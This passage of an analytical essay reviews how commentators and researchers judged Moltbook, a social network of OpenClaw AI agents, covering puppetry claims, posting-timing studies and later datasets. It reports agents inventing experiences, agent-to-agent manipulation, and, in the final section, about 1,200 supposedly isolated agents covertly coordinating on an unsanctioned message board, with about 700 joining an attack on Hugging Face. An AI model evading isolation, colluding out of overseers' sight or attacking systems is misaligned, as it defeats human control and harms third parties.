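No published study appears to have traced how these quotations spread between accounts and newsrooms. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) uses 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments, but it is about how people use OpenClaw, and its collection only begins on 31 January. The blog Making Science Public gathered metaphors from the coverage and found that Skynet dominated the science-fiction references. Its author called the collection "snapshots" and used Claude to help find examples, so it isn't a representative sample.

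The closest thing to a measurement comes from YouScan, which sells software for tracking social media. Writing for the company, Zhydkova (2026) reported in *Moltbook* that there were more than 500,000 mentions, with a peak of 50,000 on 31 January. The software classed 87% of them as neutral, 10% as negative and 2.6% as positive. These figures don't show the mass panic or mass enthusiasm described in headlines, although such software may well count a shared news story as neutral however alarming its content. Among images, 47% featured crypto hype and only 10% featured security warnings.

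Zhydkova said the 31 January news of the exposed database caused a lasting rise in negative mentions, to between 10% and 15%. That may be right, but Musk's second remark, the Axios article and Ma's first article all appeared the same day, and Karpathy's warning came the night before. Daily totals can't separate their effects. The dates show the order of the remarks and articles, but not how much any one of them influenced the rest.

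## The sceptics, the observers in between, and what later data showed

Some of the people who played Moltbook down thought the posts were imitation or staged, others expected the site to fade, and a few thought the only real danger was careless computer security. Gary Marcus told readers to stay away from OpenClaw but also called Moltbook "one of the wildest experiments in AI history".

### Imitation and puppetry

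Language models learn from large amounts of Reddit text, so a model given something like a Reddit thread will produce something like a Reddit reply. Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) used this in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype* to argue that the conversations were at best interactive fiction, and that readers supplied the "emergence" themselves. Willison called the posts about consciousness and identity "the expected science fiction slop".

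Will Douglas Heaven's "AI theater" article for MIT Technology Review emphasised the people behind the agents more. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) recommended the article in *On Moltbook* and quoted its description of even bot-written posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". The article also quoted Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which develops agents for businesses, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

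These two objections can both be true of the site as a whole, but the same post is poor evidence for both. If models drift into talk of consciousness whenever they read a forum, nobody needs to dictate such a post, and a post that an owner did dictate is little evidence of what models do on their own. Greyling's version also goes too far, since an agent on a heartbeat can post for days without anyone directing a particular post.

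Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* that he had asked his own copy of Claude to take part and that its comments were much like all the others, so people did not have to write this material. But he tested only one agent, which wrote comments rather than viral posts, and he warned that "any particularly interesting post might be human-initiated". A few days later he searched X for the prompts that owners were using. He found three, including "go viral" and "post something provocative", and one agent that was discussing its prompt instead of following it. Four cases are very few, and owners who gave detailed orders had less reason to mention them.

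A post that a person directed could also lead agents to write many more without direction. Fortune (2026) explained that a post about robot consciousness enters the context window (the text a model takes as input) of every agent that reads it, and prompts more posts like it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, called Moltbook a "shared fictional context". That seems a better description than "fake" or "autonomous", because it covers a story that a person started and agents continued.

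### Real causes and real effects

Alexander did not think that imitation settled the matter, because a chatbot that imitates a helpful cook well enough gives you an actual recipe. In his second Astral Codex Ten post, on 2 February, he set aside whether agents feel anything and asked whether their posts had real causes and effects. For example, he asked whether an agent that complains about its work on a cryptocurrency site is really working on one, and whether it would avoid such work later if it had the choice. He also asked whether agents would stop using tools in their ordinary jobs if a religion forbade them to use tools on the Sabbath.

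The examples give mixed evidence on whether real events caused the agents' posts. An agent called Emma told a story from the previous year, which other agents doubted because the software was so new. Alexander, however, found a matching comment on Reddit from eight months earlier. Another agent thanked a fellow poster for ending its "weeks" of debate about software design, which Alexander thought it had made up. An X user called N8 Programs reported that an agent had described a conversation with its owner that never took place.

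Alexander saw few real effects, and his verdict for the moment was "not too real yet". Agents founded religions, political movements and businesses, then mostly dropped them. He blamed their limited time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, could complete about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. Four hours is enough to write a manifesto but not to lead a movement. One agent had proposed a strike against the companies that supply the models, provisionally for 1 March, and two others had offered to join. Alexander said that even a small strike would shift his view.

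Crustafarianism was an exception that had kept going for three days and gained followers, and the owner of its founding agent said this had happened "while I slept". Alexander guessed, admittedly without conclusive evidence, that such successes came from human guidance, a standing prompt or odd software. This weakens his argument, because he can count projects that die as evidence of the limit and dismiss any that survive.

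He also expected his verdict to become outdated. Agents' time horizons were doubling about every five months, so agents that could only announce a strike might one day carry one out. He thought their pretend plotting could become real if they grew more competent, and he was unsure whether a model's safety training would still hold while it role-played a resentful lobster.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought most of Moltbook was real, but that the more viral an item was, the more likely someone had engineered or faked it. His view fits both Alexander's test and Stewart's check of the viral screenshots. The pattern is a selection effect, because people with something to sell write for attention, and the public mainly saw what got attention. Mowshowitz did not estimate the proportions. He was also less charmed than Alexander. By the time he looked on 31 January, a day after Alexander's first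 tour, he found the posts "normal and imitative and performative".

Willison also belongs in this middle group, although his word "slop" sounds dismissive. In the same post, he said that browsing the site was "so much fun" and that it held "a ton of genuinely useful information". His example was an agent's account of learning to operate its owner's Android phone from another computer, which linked to a setup guide he found really useful.

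### A passing fad

Sam Altman said at the Cisco AI Summit in San Francisco on 3 February that Moltbook might be a passing fad, "but OpenClaw is not". The Jerusalem Post reports his reason, which was that software that can both write code and use a computer "is here to stay". The headline of Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Altman dismisses Moltbook as likely fad* (2026) mentions only his remark about Moltbook. Eleven days later OpenClaw's creator announced that he was joining OpenAI, so Altman was hardly a neutral judge of the software. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, also played the site down, but Meta bought it in March.

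OpenClaw had a precedent in AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let a language model pursue goals on the open internet. AutoGPT was hugely popular for a few weeks, but it got stuck in loops and ran up large bills, and it was largely forgotten by the end of that year. Marcus expected OpenClaw to last only slightly longer.

The activity figures support Altman on Moltbook. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia followed the site until 6 October. The number of agents that posted or commented in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell by more than 90%. By the end, only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day, but the site still received roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of new comments a day. That is more activity than most fads leave behind. However, an agent's heartbeat, the scheduled prompt that makes it act, runs until somebody switches it off, so some of those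 agents may belong to owners who no longer check on them.

### Ordinary computer security

Marcus objected mainly to the security risks, not to claims that the agents meant what they wrote. In *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, he quoted the security researcher Nathan Hamiel, who called the software "basically just AutoGPT with more access and worse consequences". Hamiel said that such an agent operates as its owner. Phones keep apps separate, and browsers stop one website from reading another's data, but these barriers don't protect you from an agent that has the same permissions when it reads your mail as when it visits a stranger's page. Marcus advised anyone who cared about security or privacy not to use OpenClaw, and not to type a password on a friend's machine that had it installed.

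The best reply to Marcus's advice is that people were getting too much out of these agents to stop using them. Willison, who had not been "brave enough" to install OpenClaw, thought it was the most likely candidate for AI's equivalent of the Challenger disaster. But he also pointed to an owner whose agent had bought a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. He saw whether anyone could build a safe version as the open question. The most promising design he knew of, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, was ten months old, and he had not yet seen a convincing implementation. Marcus's advice was sound for readers who would follow it, but it didn't help the many who wouldn't. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, also told people not to use Moltbook, and added that its flaws gave the builders of later sites a reason to do better.

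Part of the danger may also be too new to call "ordinary". Marcus cited two researchers, Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam, who had set up an observatory to follow Moltbook in real time. They reported that techniques for one AI to manipulate another were "both effective and scalable". Harmful text that agents pass on to other agents is a newer problem than stolen passwords, and Karpathy had listed it among his worries.

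### What the timing of posts can show

Li made the most ambitious attempt to find out who was behind the viral posts, relying mainly on when accounts posted rather than on what they said. An agent left to its heartbeat should post fairly evenly, while an owner who steps in should produce bursts and gaps.

For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts (a measure of how much they vary) by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a score of about 0.1. Gaps of 6 minutes, 6 minutes, 12 minutes and 16 hours have nearly the same average but score about 1.7. Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%) and those above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8%), with the rest in between. The five-post minimum excluded 82% of the 55,932 accounts, so these percentages describe roughly 9,800 of them.

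Li then looked for the first account to post each of six viral themes, and compared how common the themes were before and after the site's 44-hour outage. Every owner had to reconnect when the site came back.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share of posts after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" stories | Could not be classified | 3.9-fold |
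| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Claims of consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the six started with a clearly autonomous account. The study's summary counts four irregular origins, but the fourth is the anti-human manifesto, whose first author scored 0.88, inside the mixed range. Li classed it as irregular because the theme fell from 0.43% of posts before the reset to 0.06% after it. Posts of this kind had frightened people most, but they were rare even before the reset.

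Li interprets the declines as a sign that these themes needed people to keep them going. The "my human" stories complicate that interpretation, because Li attributes them to a suggestion in Moltbook's own files, not to owners, yet they declined more than either consciousness or religion. Novelty was also wearing off, which alone would have made some themes less common.

The reset isn't a clean experiment either, because agents on a heartbeat also lost their keys and needed an owner to reconnect them. Li's account of who came back first is inconsistent. In one passage, the heartbeat agents resumed before their owners re-engaged. In another, the human-influenced accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours.

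The larger problem is that timing shows an agent's schedule, not who chose its subject. An agent that preaches the Church of Molt because of instructions in its character file would post regularly and count as autonomous. An owner who shuts a laptop at irregular hours can make an undirected agent look human-influenced. Li had no set of posts with known authors to check the method against, and the signs of prompting Li looked for in the text had almost no connection with the timing scores. Li also treats the polish of the first consciousness post as a hint that a human wrote it, but this is weak evidence because these models readily produce polished essays on machine consciousness.

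The study considerably weakens the case that the famous themes arose spontaneously, but its conclusion that they were "overwhelmingly human-driven" goes beyond the evidence.

One finding changed between versions. The first version, dated 7 February, described human influence as fading quickly down a chain of replies, with a half-life of 0.65 replies. The latest version gives half-lives of 0.58 replies for threads started by human-influenced accounts and 0.72 for those started by autonomous ones, so both kinds quickly lose the character of their opening post. The fading described in the first version is therefore largely a feature of how these agents talk to each other, whether or not a human influenced the opening post.

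### Eight months of posts

Later datasets are far larger. The latest version of the analysis by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia covers 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments. These datasets are more useful for studying how the agents behaved together than for determining who directed them.

The agents resemble people on Reddit or Twitter in several respects. A few posts attract huge discussions, while most attract very little comment. Attention also fades at a similar rate, with a ten-hour-old post receiving new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. These patterns held in monthly samples from February to August.

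Voting differs from Reddit, where a discussion with twice as many comments tends to have about twice as many upvotes. On Moltbook it has only about 1.7 times as many. The researchers tested four explanations and ruled them all out, including the author's standing and hidden disapproval, which they rejected because only 0.31% of votes were downvotes. The agents' conversations were also shallow. As a discussion grew, more agents replied to the original post, but the chains of replies hardly got longer, and the typical maximum was three levels.

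It is unclear how much the similarities mean. Moltbook copied Reddit's design, and a feed that puts popular posts at the top will concentrate attention whether the readers are people or AI agents. The researchers also had to remove 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded, which made up 0.8% of the total but carried about half of all the stored comments. They concede that they cannot fully verify the agents' autonomy. Like Alexander, they argue from the volume of activity, which doesn't rule out scripts or standing instructions.

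Other researchers looked for signs of a society and found few. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* summarised a study from the University of Maryland and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence as finding that, despite millions of posts, the agents did not learn from each other or form anything like social structures. The study, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), assumes that no humans were in the interaction loop, which Moltbook could not guarantee. This weakens the negative result only slightly, since any human help evidently didn't produce a society either.

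*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit using data up to the end of July. On Reddit, a community's name is a fair guide to what its members discuss. Moltbook's communities were more alike, and their discussions became less tied to their subjects over time. Its agents were also less likely than Reddit users to return each other's attention. Li had found that only about 1% of links between agents went both ways, but the data included only some of the comments, which would make that figure too low.

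The agents' writing also grew more alike. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) followed 181,585 agents for nearly five months and compared their text with 10 million posts and comments by people on Reddit. The agents' writing drifted modestly away from human writing, and some agents converged less than others. The agents furthest from human writing tended to have owners who treated Moltbook as a new world to explore and let their agents develop beyond their first instructions. This complicates the puppetry argument, because these owners contributed partly by holding back.

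By November, researchers had settled on a modest use for the site. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes it as a valuable large-scale testbed that offers only limited evidence of autonomy, because public posts do not show how much an agent's owner was steering it.

### The message board of July 2026

Stronger evidence about what networks of agents can do came from a cybersecurity test in July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board during the test. They used it to coordinate work that none of them could have done alone, and about 700 went on to join an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

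This is most relevant to Karpathy's claim that large networks of agents deserved attention in principle, whatever Moltbook looked like at the time. By Alexander's test, the July messages had real effects. The agents also kept up joint projects for days, which Alexander had thought Moltbook's agents could not do without human help. This also weakens the argument that nothing will come of the agents' behaviour because they are only imitating humans.

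The July evidence does not show who wrote Moltbook's manifestos. The July agents ran on newer models and were all trying to beat the same test, while Moltbook's agents had no common task. METR also had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, whereas Moltbook's observers had only the posts.
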